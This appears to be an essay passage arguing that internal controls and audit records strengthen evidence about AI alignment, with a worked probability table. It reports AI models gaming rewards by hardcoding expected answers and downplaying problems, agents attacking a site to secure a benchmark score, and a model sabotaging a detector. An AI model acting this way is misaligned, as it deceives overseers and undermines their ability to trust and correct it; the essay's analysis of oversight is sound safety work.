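Some people who worry about misalignment think internal controls mostly check for the wrong things. The reward-hacking experiment is good evidence for this view, because a company could follow every procedure and still release the misaligned model. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that misalignment increasingly takes the form of trying to score well by unintended means, such as writing the expected answers into a program or playing down problems. Models can behave this way without any employee having broken a rule.

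The events of 2026 also fit this view. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to secure a benchmark score, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because someone had tampered with it. Controls also take up engineers' time, and a week spent collecting approvals for an auditor could have been spent looking for flaws in the reward code. A clean report might even do harm if directors take "all controls operated effectively" to mean that the model is safe.

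Controls matter because alignment evidence comes from people and computers that can make mistakes. MacDiarmid and colleagues could attribute the sabotage to reward hacking because they knew what the model had trained on and could compare it with a model that had never learned to cheat. Without training records, they would have had several possible explanations for the sabotage. Anthropic's accidental exposure of private reasoning to the reward code was a control failure that directly weakened a safety argument.

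AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, a report from May 2026, says that safety increasingly depends on being able to audit models before deployment, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. All three require trustworthy records. Controls can also limit a misaligned model even if nobody has diagnosed the misalignment. If a model sabotages a detector, a separate reviewer may find the fault whatever the model's reasons, and a log that the model cannot edit will show who made the change.

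How much the controls add depends on how good the alignment tests are. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an aligned model always passes the tests. Without sound controls, there is a 20% chance that the tests are worthless, perhaps because they were run on the wrong checkpoint or the questions had leaked into the training data. A misaligned model always passes a worthless test.

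| Share of misaligned models that a valid test catches | Chance that a model is misaligned after it passes, without sound controls | The same chance with sound controls |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 0.6% |

Sound controls lower the remaining risk by about a sixth when tests are weak and by almost four-fifths when tests are strong. People who think today's tests are poor therefore have a point when they say better tests should come first. But controls take time to build, and a company that waits until its tests are good will lose much of the benefit.

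The example covers only the controls' effect on evidence about alignment. The controls also guard against theft and tampering, which would be worth doing even if every model were aligned. On balance, the argument for building them now seems stronger, as long as nobody treats them as a test of the model's motives.

An auditor can help by reporting on the two questions separately. The auditor would first state whether the company ran its planned tests on the model it released and recorded the results honestly. The auditor would then give an estimate, based on trials with planted faults, of how often those tests catch misaligned models, and state how much less certain that figure is for misalignment that nobody planted. If the company has no such estimate, the auditor should say so next to the test results, where a director will see it.
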